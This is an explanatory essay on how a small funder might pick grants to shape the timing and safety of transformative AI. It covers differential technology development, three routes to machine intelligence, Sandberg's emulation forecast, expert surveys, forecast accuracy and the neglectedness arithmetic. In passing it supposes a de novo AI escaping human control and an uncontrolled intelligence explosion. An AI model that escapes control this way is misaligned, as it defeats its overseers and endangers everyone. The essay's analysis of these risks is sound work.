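# How a small funder can choose where to influence the timing and risk of transformative AI

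## The choice facing a small funder

Some charitable foundations and research institutes spend a few million dollars a year trying to make the arrival of transformative AI go well. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A funder with this budget has to choose what to support, and there is no settled method for choosing. It could fund alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want, or brain emulation, which tries to run a working model of a particular person's brain on a computer. It could also fund defensive technology such as better computer security or faster vaccines, independent testing of AI companies' models, or people who work on policy.

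The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, meant it to be more inclusive than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine at least as capable as a person in most or all kinds of thinking. An AI that did most of the world's chemistry but couldn't follow a joke might transform society without being general. But the term's breadth also makes it vague. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be. Two funders who disagree about when transformative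 AI will come may have different events in mind.

The *decisive technology* is the one whose arrival does most to determine how the transition to superhuman intelligence goes. The *counterfactual effect* of a grant is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. *Leverage* is the counterfactual effect on the outcome of one more unit of money or work.

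Suppose a foundation pays $1 million for a test that detects whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, and an AI company would otherwise have paid for the same test eighteen months later. The grant only makes the test available eighteen months sooner. If no model in that time is capable enough to fail the test, the grant achieves close to nothing, however good the test is.

So a technology can be decisive and still offer a small funder almost no leverage, because so much money is already behind it. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports high-impact technologies, gives $5 million a year in research grants for neurotechnology that might make AI safer, according to its page for *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop*. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. The 2026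 total is a *Financial Times* count made after first-quarter earnings, reported by Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. It is about 145,000 times what Foresight gives each year, and some of the companies have since raised their plans.

The $5 million is probably the budget for the whole programme, since Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offers $4.5–5.5 million a year across four areas, including neurotechnology. A listing on fundsforNGOs, a third-party site, puts the 2026 programme at about $3 million. The $725 billion is capital spending rather than research spending. As Bloomberg reported in *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026), the money goes mainly on equipment for AI data centres, and much of that equipment will serve paying customers. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion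 of her company's $190 billion to higher prices for memory chips and components, which add nothing to what the company can do. Still, if only one dollar in a hundred went on research into more capable AI (an illustrative guess), the ratio would be 1,450 to one.

Foresight's call for proposals is a fair example of how a small funder responds to a gap like this. It excludes general alignment research because many funders already pay for it, and invites high-risk projects in neglected areas. Foresight's past grants ranged from $10,000 to a little over $300,000.

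### What a grant can change

A grant can change when a technology arrives, whether it or a rival arrives first, and how safe it is on arrival. These effects don't necessarily move together, though people often talk about "speeding up the good stuff" as if they did.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists his reasons for thinking that faster computer chips are probably bad. They bring machine intelligence sooner, and they let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. They also mean that a great deal of spare computing power is available when the first very capable system appears, so it could improve quickly and leave people less time to respond. Faster chips therefore bring the date forward and make safety worse, but they may not change the order in which technologies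 arrive, since every route to machine intelligence needs chips. A grant for independent testing, by contrast, could make a system safer without changing when it arrives.

Date and safety are connected, though, and *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the connection formally. In the model, society doesn't know at the start whether a technology is in a good state or a bad one. Scaling it up slowly has value because people learn about the risks over time. An extension adds a second benefit. The technology can move from bad to good as researchers find fixes and governments build institutions, and the rate at which this happens is the same or lower when the technology is already in use at a larger scale. If the rate is zero because nobody is working on fixes, this second benefit disappears. A funder who pays for delay therefore has to consider who will use the extra time to make the technology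 safer.

### Differential technology development and the completion conjecture

The best-known principle for deciding what to speed up is *differential technological development*, which Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. He thought that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. For something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology, the principle favours promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Work that helps attack and defence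 equally is neutral for security, unless a country one trusts is doing it.

Bostrom added in a parenthesis that how far people can do any of this "depends on how we define 'we'". A coalition of governments might be able to do a great deal, but a foundation with $5 million might be able to do very little. A good part of the disagreement about small grants is over how much a funder of that size can do.

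Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, restates the principle as changing the relative timing of technologies to take advantage of the ways some reduce the risks of others. Some technologies modify a dangerous one, as carbon capture does for a fossil-fuel power plant, while others defend against it or replace it. Whether a given technology really protects anyone is often disputed. As a historical example, Sandberg argues that there was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

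The principle of differential technology development does not by itself settle whether a funder should try to hasten or delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early because it would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. By his 2014 book, according to the reading group's summary, he thought an earlier arrival was probably bad because he judged the danger of waiting to be low compared with the danger of the transition. Two funders could therefore both have followed the principle, with one trying to hasten superintelligence based on his earlier view and the other trying to delay it based on his later one.

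The principle rests on the *technological completion conjecture*, which Bostrom (2009) set out in full in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. The conjecture is about general capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular devices. Funding can bring a capability sooner, but if the conjecture holds, a neglected one will still arrive eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. According to Bostrom, the conjecture could be false if some capability is physically possible but too hard to reach even with unlimited effort, or if people never develop a technology that they could have developed.

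The history of bans gives the conjecture partial support. Sandberg reviewed a long list of bans, on things from margarine to nuclear weapons, and found none that worked perfectly, though several have worked fairly well. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has broad support, and there seems to be little interest in such weapons. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held because hardly anyone wants it. He thinks bans work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision. Frontier AI needs such facilities, but it has many developers and enormous demand, so a funder probably shouldn't count on anyone stopping it permanently.

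If someone eventually builds every feasible technology, people can still influence when each one arrives, in what order, and which laws, institutions, safety methods and defences are in place by then. The conjecture that every feasible technology will be built sets no deadline. Helicopters came centuries after Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and that still counts as completion. A twenty-year delay is compatible with the conjecture, and so is a very different outcome after it, because, as Bostrom noted, the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the social and legal setting, people's choices and luck.

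### Three routes to human-level machine intelligence

Discussing the order in which technologies arrive only makes sense if more than one could lead to transformative AI. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three such technologies.

*De novo AI* is AI that people design from the ground up instead of copying it from the brain. Today's large AI models are examples. Eth named two main inputs, computing hardware and AI research, and thought that sufficient amounts of both would be enough to produce it. Better chips let researchers test algorithms faster and use methods that need a lot of computing, and better algorithms help engineers design chips. Further upstream, nanotechnology helps by supplying new materials as silicon reaches its limits. The big four companies direct their capital spending overwhelmingly to this route.

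*Neuromorphic AI* borrows working principles from the brain without copying a particular person's brain. It requires hardware and conceptual neuroscience, meaning that researchers must understand how some part of the brain produces intelligence well enough to write an algorithm that does the same. Eth reports Bostrom's view that this is the most dangerous of the routes. The result would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to align with any chosen set of values, but it would lack the compassion and other safeguards that a copied human mind might have.

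*Whole brain emulation* is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Researchers would scan the brain, translate the scan into a model and run it on a computer. This probably takes more hardware than neuromorphic AI because the model has to reproduce so much detail. It also relies more on knowledge of details than of concepts. Eth thought it unlikely to succeed without nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record inside living tissue at the level of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells where much of the brain's information processing happens.

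Advances in neuroscience and hardware help both of the brain-based routes, so it is hard to fund one alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without any grant de novo AI would reach human level in year 20, neuromorphic AI in year 22 and whole brain emulation in year 25. A funder who wants emulation to come first pays for better neural probes, which bring emulation forward to year 21. But neuroscientists also use the probes to learn enough about how the brain works to bring neuromorphic AI forward to year 18. The first human-level machine now arrives two years sooner than it would have without the grant, and it is the kind Bostrom feared most. (These shifts are exaggerated to show their direction, since a few million dollars is unlikely to move any of the dates by years.) This is an example of *spillover*, in which progress on one technology also advances another, possibly more dangerous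 one. Eth accepted the point and recommended speeding up emulation only if doing so made emulation gain significantly on neuromorphic AI.

Some funders try to change the order in which technologies arrive. Foresight Institute's *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* presents brain emulation as a possible route to "a re-ordering of technology arrival", in which software minds that already share human values would lower the risk from unaligned AGI.

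### Three ways to choose

One approach is to forecast which technology will be decisive and back it, on the view that a small influence on that technology matters more than a large influence on a less important one. Another is to look for the place where modest resources most change speed, likelihood or safety, whether or not the technology there turns out to be decisive. People who distrust both kinds of estimate prefer robust options, which do reasonably well under many assumptions about the future, and spread their money over varied grants.

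## The case for forecasting the decisive technology

The case for starting with a forecast is that the first superhuman system may largely determine what happens afterwards. Suppose a foundation spends its whole budget on making brain emulation safe, but a de novo AI escapes human control ten years before anyone can emulate a brain. The foundation would have spent its money on a technology that nobody got the chance to build.

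Most of the argument comes from two works. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, argued for three claims. There is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow through an "intelligence explosion", and an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could do enormous good. An intelligence explosion, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is a rapid jump from fairly modest ability to superhuman ability, usually because the AI keeps improving itself. Bostrom's book added that a project far enough ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Together these claims support an argument that runs roughly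 as follows:

1. More than one technology could produce the first superhuman system, and nobody knows for certain which one will.
2. A superhuman machine may follow a human-level one so quickly that whoever gets there first controls what comes next.
3. Methods for making one kind of system safe mostly don't work on another kind.
4. A small funder can't pay for serious safety work on every route.
5. So it should first work out which route is likely to win, and then pay for safety on that route.

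In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom wrote that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence, but acknowledged that we don't know which will get there first.

The claim about speed is harder to support. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of specialists for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked how likely superintelligence was to arrive within two years, and within thirty, of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 10% and 75%, or 5% and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers who replied. Rivals would have hardly any time to catch up in two years, but they might well do so in thirty, and safety work on the runner-up could then matter a great deal.

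How well safety work carries over from one technology to another depends on the kind of work. Bostrom hoped that the people who build the first human-level AI could prove theorems about how it will behave as it becomes more intelligent. Theorems about a hand-designed program would be little help with a brain emulation, where safety depends on whose brain the researchers scan and how faithful the copy is. But better computer security is useful whichever technology comes first, and so is a government office that knows how to test a dangerous system. The case for forecasting the decisive technology is therefore strongest for technical safety research.

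If emulation came first, people would probably go on to build de novo AI, so research on the safety of de novo AI would still be useful, only later. Research on the safety of emulations, however, might never be useful if de novo AI came first. *Superintelligence 27* describes building de novo AI after emulation as a second transition, and Bostrom was unsure whether emulation would still lower the risk once both transitions are counted.

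A weaker version of the argument holds even if the first system doesn't settle everything. Let *p* be the probability that a given route comes first, and *s* the amount by which a grant would lower the chance of disaster if that route does. Ignoring any benefit on other routes, the grant is worth *p* × *s*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that de novo AI has an 80% chance of coming first and emulation a 10% chance. For a grant on emulation safety to be worth as much as one on de novo AI safety, its *s* must be eight times as large. A funder who doesn't consider which route will come first will overlook this large handicap.

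However, the forecast gives only *p*. If a thousand other people are already working on the technology most likely to be decisive, *s* may be tiny, which is why the researcher Ben Garfinkel objects that importance does not imply leverage.

Even a funder who hopes to change which technology arrives first needs to forecast when each will arrive. In Bostrom's view, promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. If AI is going to arrive forty years before emulation, a small grant won't change the order.

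### Forecasting one route: a model of brain emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when the first whole brain emulation might arrive. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to produce a probability distribution. Sandberg assumed that emulation needs the computing power to simulate a brain in sufficient detail, a project that can afford it, a scanner good enough to capture at least one human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

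Each run of the model goes like this:

1. Sandberg draws the level of detail at which the computer must model the brain. The distribution centres on detailed electrophysiology, the electrical behaviour of nerve cells, with a spread of about one level on a scale that includes neurons, synapses and molecules. The level determines how many parts the computer has to simulate, and so the computing power required, *C*.
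2. He draws a budget for computing, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion. Budgets from $1 million to $10 million are as likely as budgets from $100 million to $1 billion.
3. He generates a future for computing power per dollar, *M(t)*. To do this he takes a random sample from historical data on computing and fits an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off as computers approach physical limits. Each new sample gives a different curve.
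4. The hardware is ready in the first year *t* when *M(t)* × *B* is at least *C*.
5. He draws a date within the next thirty years for the start of serious research on scanning. Scanning succeeds after a further period with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten. The time needed to interpret the scans starts from the same date but has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of thirty years.
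6. Emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so its date is the latest of the three.

In one run with invented numbers, simulating a brain needs 10^20 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and the project has $100 million for computing. The hardware is ready once a dollar buys 10^12 MIPS, which happens in 2058. Research starts in 2030, the scanner works by 2044, and neuroscientists can interpret the scans by 2065, so emulation arrives in 2065. A grant that made the scanner ready five years earlier would not change this date, because the neuroscience would still take until 2065.

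Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. He also tried a different historical dataset, collected by the economist William Nordhaus, and a version in which computing power keeps growing exponentially.

| Hardware assumption | Median date, if emulation ever arrives | Middle half of the dates | Runs in which hardware is never good enough | Last to arrive: hardware / scanning / neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
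| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 56% / 8% / 35% |
| S-shaped curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 32% / 17% / 51% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none | usually hardware |

The median dates cover only the runs in which emulation arrives, so an earlier median is not necessarily a more optimistic forecast. The median on the Nordhaus data is five years earlier than on the main data, but emulation arrives in only 49% of the Nordhaus runs. Across all runs, the chance of emulation is about 25% by 2059 on the Nordhaus data and 40% by 2064 on the main data.

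The future of computing hardware has the largest effect on the result. Sandberg's 90% interval for computing power per dollar in 2100 runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 MIPS, a range of about 37 powers of ten, while the project's budget varies by only three powers of ten. Replacing the S-shaped curve with an exponential one moves the median half a century later, because the exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. The level of detail also matters, since Sandberg thought emulation unlikely to be feasible at all if the computer has to model something like the brain's full set of proteins, which would need more than 10^27 MIPS.

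The neuroscience is the weakest part of Sandberg's model. He called it the hardest part to estimate and thought estimating it was probably impossible, because researchers will learn what kind of problem they face too late for comparison with similar projects to be useful. He also assumed that brains are computable and that a scanner can capture what matters. He advised readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines his own guesses.

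Still, a funder can use the model to estimate which technology will arrive last, as well as when emulation will arrive. In the main version scanning is last in only 8% of runs, so a grant that sped up scanning and nothing else would bring emulation forward in about 8% of them. Sandberg noted that better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience as well, which the model leaves out, so the true share could be higher. The bottleneck also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will probably emulate small animals for years before they can afford to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could be sudden, at a time when computers are already cheap enough to run huge numbers of emulations at once (billions for a million dollars in the most extreme runs).

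To forecast which route will come first, the funder has to compare dates for emulation and AI. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. In the main version of Sandberg's forecast, emulation had a 2.4% chance of arriving before then, even assuming it arrives eventually. Taken at face value, these numbers put emulation's chance of coming first at slightly over half at most, and probably a good deal less, since de novo AI could also come first after 2040. Neither source combined the numbers this way, and this illustrative calculation ignores spillover from emulation to neuromorphic AI. But a funder who did it in 2014 would have had good reason to think emulation was unlikely to come first, and so far that looks correct.

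### What specialists expected

Specialists at the time didn't agree on which approach was most likely to produce the first human-level machine. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) collected 35 replies from people at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence. It asked how similar the first such machine would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, 12 expected a design substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 expected something completely artificial. These results are not statistically different from an even split. Several respondents said that emulating a mammal such as a monkey or a dog would be a sign that human-level machines were less than five years away.

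Müller and Bostrom surveyed a larger group and received 170 replies. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that can do most human jobs, and respondents could choose as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from neuroscience | 42.0% |
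| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knew of yet | 32.5% |
| Brain emulation | 29.0% |

Brain emulation was the only approach on which the groups differed significantly. Among people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% chose it, while none of the most-cited authors in AI did. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 100 of these authors but only 29 replied, so we can't tell what all 100 thought. If eight of the 100 had believed in emulation, a random sample of 29 would still have missed all eight about 6% of the time. The conference-goers were also a selected group, since they had come to meetings that Müller and Bostrom hosted. By a rough calculation, they cast about two-thirds of all the votes for emulation.

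By 2026 large de novo models lead by a wide margin. Nobody has built a superhuman system by any route, so the matter is not settled, but present evidence suggests that the most-cited authors who replied were right about emulation and that the enthusiasts for general AI overrated it. A funder who listened to the most-cited authors would have done better than one who listened to the enthusiasts. However, a funder in 2013 had to know which group to trust, and the people who had thought most about general AI would have seemed a reasonable choice.

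The survey was less useful for identifying the decisive technology than for ruling out emulation. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data and computing. All three were on the survey's list, but they ranked fourth, fifth and sixth, behind cognitive science. A third of respondents thought that a completely unknown method would contribute. The transformer, the network design behind most large language models, dates from 2017 and could count as either an unknown method or a better neural network.

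People could even disagree about which of the 2011 predictions is proving right. Those who call today's models de novo usually do so because engineers arrived at them mostly by experiment, without studying brains in any detail. But Bostrom's examples of what neuromorphic AI might borrow from the brain included neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning from reward), and today's developers use both. People who chose "substantially inspired by biology" and people who chose "completely artificial" could therefore both claim to have been right.

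At the same conference in 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom also asked participants how likely it was that Watson, an IBM computer, would beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. The specialists were only mildly confident, even though a yes-or-no question about an event a month away is about as easy as technology forecasting gets.

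### The record of long-range technology forecasts

A forecast of the decisive technology has to look much further ahead than a month. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, because Open Philanthropy relied on them in its grantmaking. His main finding was that the record of past forecasts is hard to learn from.

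One reason is that people tend to state long-range forecasts too vaguely for anyone to judge. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and a chess program might or might not count. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to check. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to interpret, since being right half the time is good for someone who claimed to be 50% sure but bad for someone who claimed to be 90% sure. There was seldom a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, and forecasters had little incentive to be accurate because often nobody planned to check.

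Muehlhauser commissioned a new study to avoid some of these problems, but it treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to some strange judgments. He advised against drawing any major conclusions from the study.

The studies he did find give mixed results. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) revisited 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were "very likely" to appear by the end of the century, 33 years later. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be both good and on time, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. But they were right about 80% of the time on computers and communication, much better than in other fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about eleven per field on average, so the 80% probably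 rests on a small number of predictions.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. It also reported that long-term forecasts did worse than random guessing. Muehlhauser wasn't convinced by its model of a random guess, and it is hard to say what would count as a random guess about a new technology. The paper also found that forecasters were as likely to put a technology's arrival too late as too early, and that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though its data could not explain why.

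The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They assessed various authors' forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high". They published this assessment two years before the forecasts were due. Muehlhauser included their study among those with many of the weaknesses he described.

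The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran better-designed experiments, but mostly over shorter periods. In his study of expert political judgment, he asked precise questions with horizons of up to 25 years. When he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. Muehlhauser pointed out that expert accuracy in these results only fell towards chance, and by less than he had expected, although people often cite them to show that it falls to chance after five years. According to Muehlhauser's footnotes, ordinary forecasters in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project did about as well as chance roughly a year before a question closed. The project's best forecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

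Albright found computing easier to forecast than other fields, and so did Fye and colleagues, which is encouraging for a funder interested in AI. Computing has had long, steady trends, and someone who extends a steady trend will often be right. But to choose between routes to machine intelligence, the funder has to compare several trends, some of them in neuroscience, where nobody has a good measure of progress. Even a well-documented trend leaves a lot of room for error. In Sandberg's model, two reasonable curves through data on computing give dates for emulation that are half a century apart.

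### What remains to forecast in 2026

People who favour forecasting can reply that this record matters less than it used to. A funder in 2014 had to guess the winning route decades ahead, but by 2026 the leading route is visible and the largest technology companies have invested in it. Funders still have to predict which bottleneck will limit safety over the next few years, which developer will build the first superhuman system, and which safety methods will work on it. These predictions cover two to five years instead of thirty, and forecasts do seem to be more accurate over shorter periods.

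This is a good reply, and it probably settles the choice between de novo AI and emulation for a funder who only wants to back safety work on the likely winner. Funding emulation safety would now require a special argument, for instance that de novo AI is about to stall or that someone can make emulation overtake it.

The narrower questions are closer, but that doesn't make all of them easier. Choosing the developer is like predicting which party will control a legislature two elections from now, a question Tetlock put to his experts. Muehlhauser thought the election outcome probably couldn't be predicted better than chance. Two AI companies with similar models and budgets may be just as hard to choose between, and a funder who ties a grant to one company's systems could find that another company's matter more.

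A funder can at least work on finding the bottleneck, but Sandberg's results suggest caution. In his main version, hardware was most often the last to arrive, but with different data on the same subject, it was neuroscience. For AI safety, the bottleneck might be trained researchers, computing power for experiments, access to the companies' best models, or the companies' willingness to use existing methods. Suppose a funder pays to train fifty researchers when the real constraint is access to the best models. The researchers will publish papers about weaker models, and the systems that matter will be about as safe as before.

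A correct forecast of the route to transformative AI helps a funder least in choosing a safety method. In 2014 Bostrom preferred a mathematical, top-down approach to AI because it would force programmers to understand what they were building. He recommended work on controlling superintelligent agents as suitable for some of the best mathematicians of the time. A funder who bet on de novo AI that year would have picked the right route, but on this advice might have paid mathematicians to prove theorems about programs that people design piece by piece. Developers instead took a path much closer to the brute-force one that Bostrom hoped to avoid. They train their models without knowing in detail how they work, and they have no general proof of how a model will behave. The theorems might still be useful, but "de novo AI" covers so many possible machines that a funder can forecast it correctly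 and still pay for safety methods that fit the wrong one.

The same could happen again. A funder in 2026 can study existing models, test safety methods on them and extend some of the trends. It can't know whether the first superhuman system will resemble those models closely enough for the methods to work, or whether a design nobody has published yet will replace them first. It also can't know whether that system will settle the outcome or only begin a long period in which rivals catch up and people correct their mistakes. Muehlhauser, writing from inside a grantmaking organisation, added that staff often can't state the things that matter most to a grant decision precisely with reasonable effort, so even years later nobody can say whether the forecast behind the grant was right.

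## The case for funding where modest resources change the outcome

A funder can correctly predict which technology will matter most and still find that its money makes no difference. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) raised this problem for an argument he found intuitively appealing. It holds that effects on future generations matter most, that technology will probably make the future very different, and that AI is likely to cause especially large changes. It concludes that people who want to influence the future should work on AI. Garfinkel accepted the premises but not the conclusion. Electricity, steel, the wheel and the steam engine all transformed the world, but he found it very hard to imagine what individuals could have done early on to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect.

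His example is an Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to go well in a way that still matters today. To extend the example, suppose he correctly predicts the importance of steam and spends his fortune on making boilers less likely to explode. He might save some lives, which is worth doing. But later engineers would have had good reason to make boilers safe without him, and it is hard to name anything that would be different today because of his work. He might do no better with politics, since he would have to guess which laws would suit a world of railways and factories he had never seen.

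Garfinkel thinks people have leverage over the long-run future only when something could go either way and the result will probably last. They must also be able to tell in advance which way is better. He considered several reasons to think AI might meet these conditions.

One is instability. Countries will compete for the military and economic benefits of AI, which might lead to a war between great powers. Garfinkel thought this plausible, but far too little research had been done to know whether AI would be destabilising at all. He added that even a mid-sized war might not affect the very long run, though he admitted that this sounded callous.

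Another is lock-in, where an early decision about the design or governance of AI persists for a very long time, as the US Constitution has. Garfinkel replied that few decisions last for centuries, apart from those behind the major religions, and that people can rarely judge what would be good to keep unchanged while everything else changes.

The last is an accident from which civilisation never recovers. Garfinkel took this seriously but thought the published arguments relied too much on toy examples in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else.

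When an audience member objected in 2018 that AI is different in kind from a steam engine, Garfinkel agreed that people might eventually hand so much responsibility to machines that they could not take it back. He didn't expect this soon, and he wasn't optimistic that work done today could shape the handover if it were to take a thousand years. Someone who now expects it within ten years can accept his whole argument and conclude that a grant made today has a lot of leverage.

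Two commenters on the transcript of Garfinkel's talk also questioned the comparison with industry. One replied that an AI accident might kill everyone, which was never true of steam, and that safety research could make such an accident less likely. The other pointed out that a wheel has to be round to work, but several kinds of AI might become very powerful, and the cost of switching could keep developers on whichever path they took first. The second reply is more useful to a small funder because it suggests that early money could matter if it arrives before developers commit to a design. The economist Robin Hanson set a similar condition in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He would normally wait for a problem to appear in substantial form before working on it, unless it offers special early leverage or requires an early choice.

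Another reason for doubt is that other people may see the problem coming. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), Garfinkel said that gradual progress makes it more likely that people will do useful work ahead of time and have institutions ready. Small failures would also show up before large ones. This would be good for the world, but an early grant would make less difference, since others would have paid for much of the same work a little later. However, Garfinkel gave climate change as an example of a problem that people saw coming and still didn't handle well enough, so a funder can't assume that somebody else will act.

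Garfinkel was still fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance. He knew of no area that offered high assurance of long-term impact, but these two had plausible routes to it. They were also extraordinarily neglected, since probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on them with the very long term in mind. The claim about neglect is the part of his case most likely to be out of date, and neglect counts heavily in the usual method for comparing problems.

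### What one more dollar buys

The usual method splits leverage into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Pablo (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the quantitative version to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed it in late 2014. It defines each factor as a ratio:

- Importance is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources.
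- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

Multiplying them gives:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

"% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel, leaving the good done by one more dollar.

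Suppose a field spends $10 million a year, and solving one percentage point of its problem would do 1,000 units of good. A 10% increase in resources would solve half a percentage point, so tractability is 0.05. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase, so neglectedness is 10 per million dollars. The product is 1,000 × 0.05 × 10, or 500 units of good for the extra $1 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

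The equation is true by definition, so the only difficulty is estimating the ratios. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls tractability "solvability" and defines it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. According to the guide, this is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting the future instead of counting existing money or staff.

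Neglectedness is useful only because funders usually can't measure directly what the next million dollars would achieve, but they can look up a field's budget. To estimate the value of the next dollar from that budget, they need an assumption about diminishing returns.

The usual assumption is that benefit grows with the logarithm of resources. If *R* is the money in a field and *k* is a constant for how much the field can achieve, then:

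benefit = *k* ln *R* + a constant

If a field's total benefit is *k* ln *R*, where *R* is the money already in it, the next dollar adds *k*/*R*, because the derivative of ln *R* is 1/*R*. Under this 1/*R* rule, if two fields have the same *k* and one has a tenth of the money, an extra dollar adds ten times as much benefit there. The rule is equivalent to assuming that tractability doesn't change as a field grows, so every doubling of resources adds the same benefit.

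For example, take two imaginary fields and measure money in millions of dollars:

| Field | *R* | *k* | Gain from an extra $1 million (*k*/*R*) | Gain from doubling the field (*k* ln 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 1.39 |
| Small | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

The large field gains twice as much from a doubling, but the small one gains 50 times as much from the next million. (The exact ratio is nearer 48, because returns already diminish slightly while the small field spends a sum equal to a tenth of its budget.)

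Cotton-Barratt explained why returns might be logarithmic. Suppose a research field has ten problems that each cost about $100,000 to solve, ten that each cost $1 million and ten that each cost $10 million, and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest problems spend $1 million on the first ten, $10 million on the next ten and $100 million on the last ten, but each batch does about as much good. He showed that this pattern roughly holds whether researchers know exactly which problems give the best value or know nothing and work on all of them at once. In one of his spreadsheet models of the second case, the value of the next unit of work fell to about a quarter as total investment rose from 200 to 1,000. Under the logarithmic rule, it would have fallen to a fifth.

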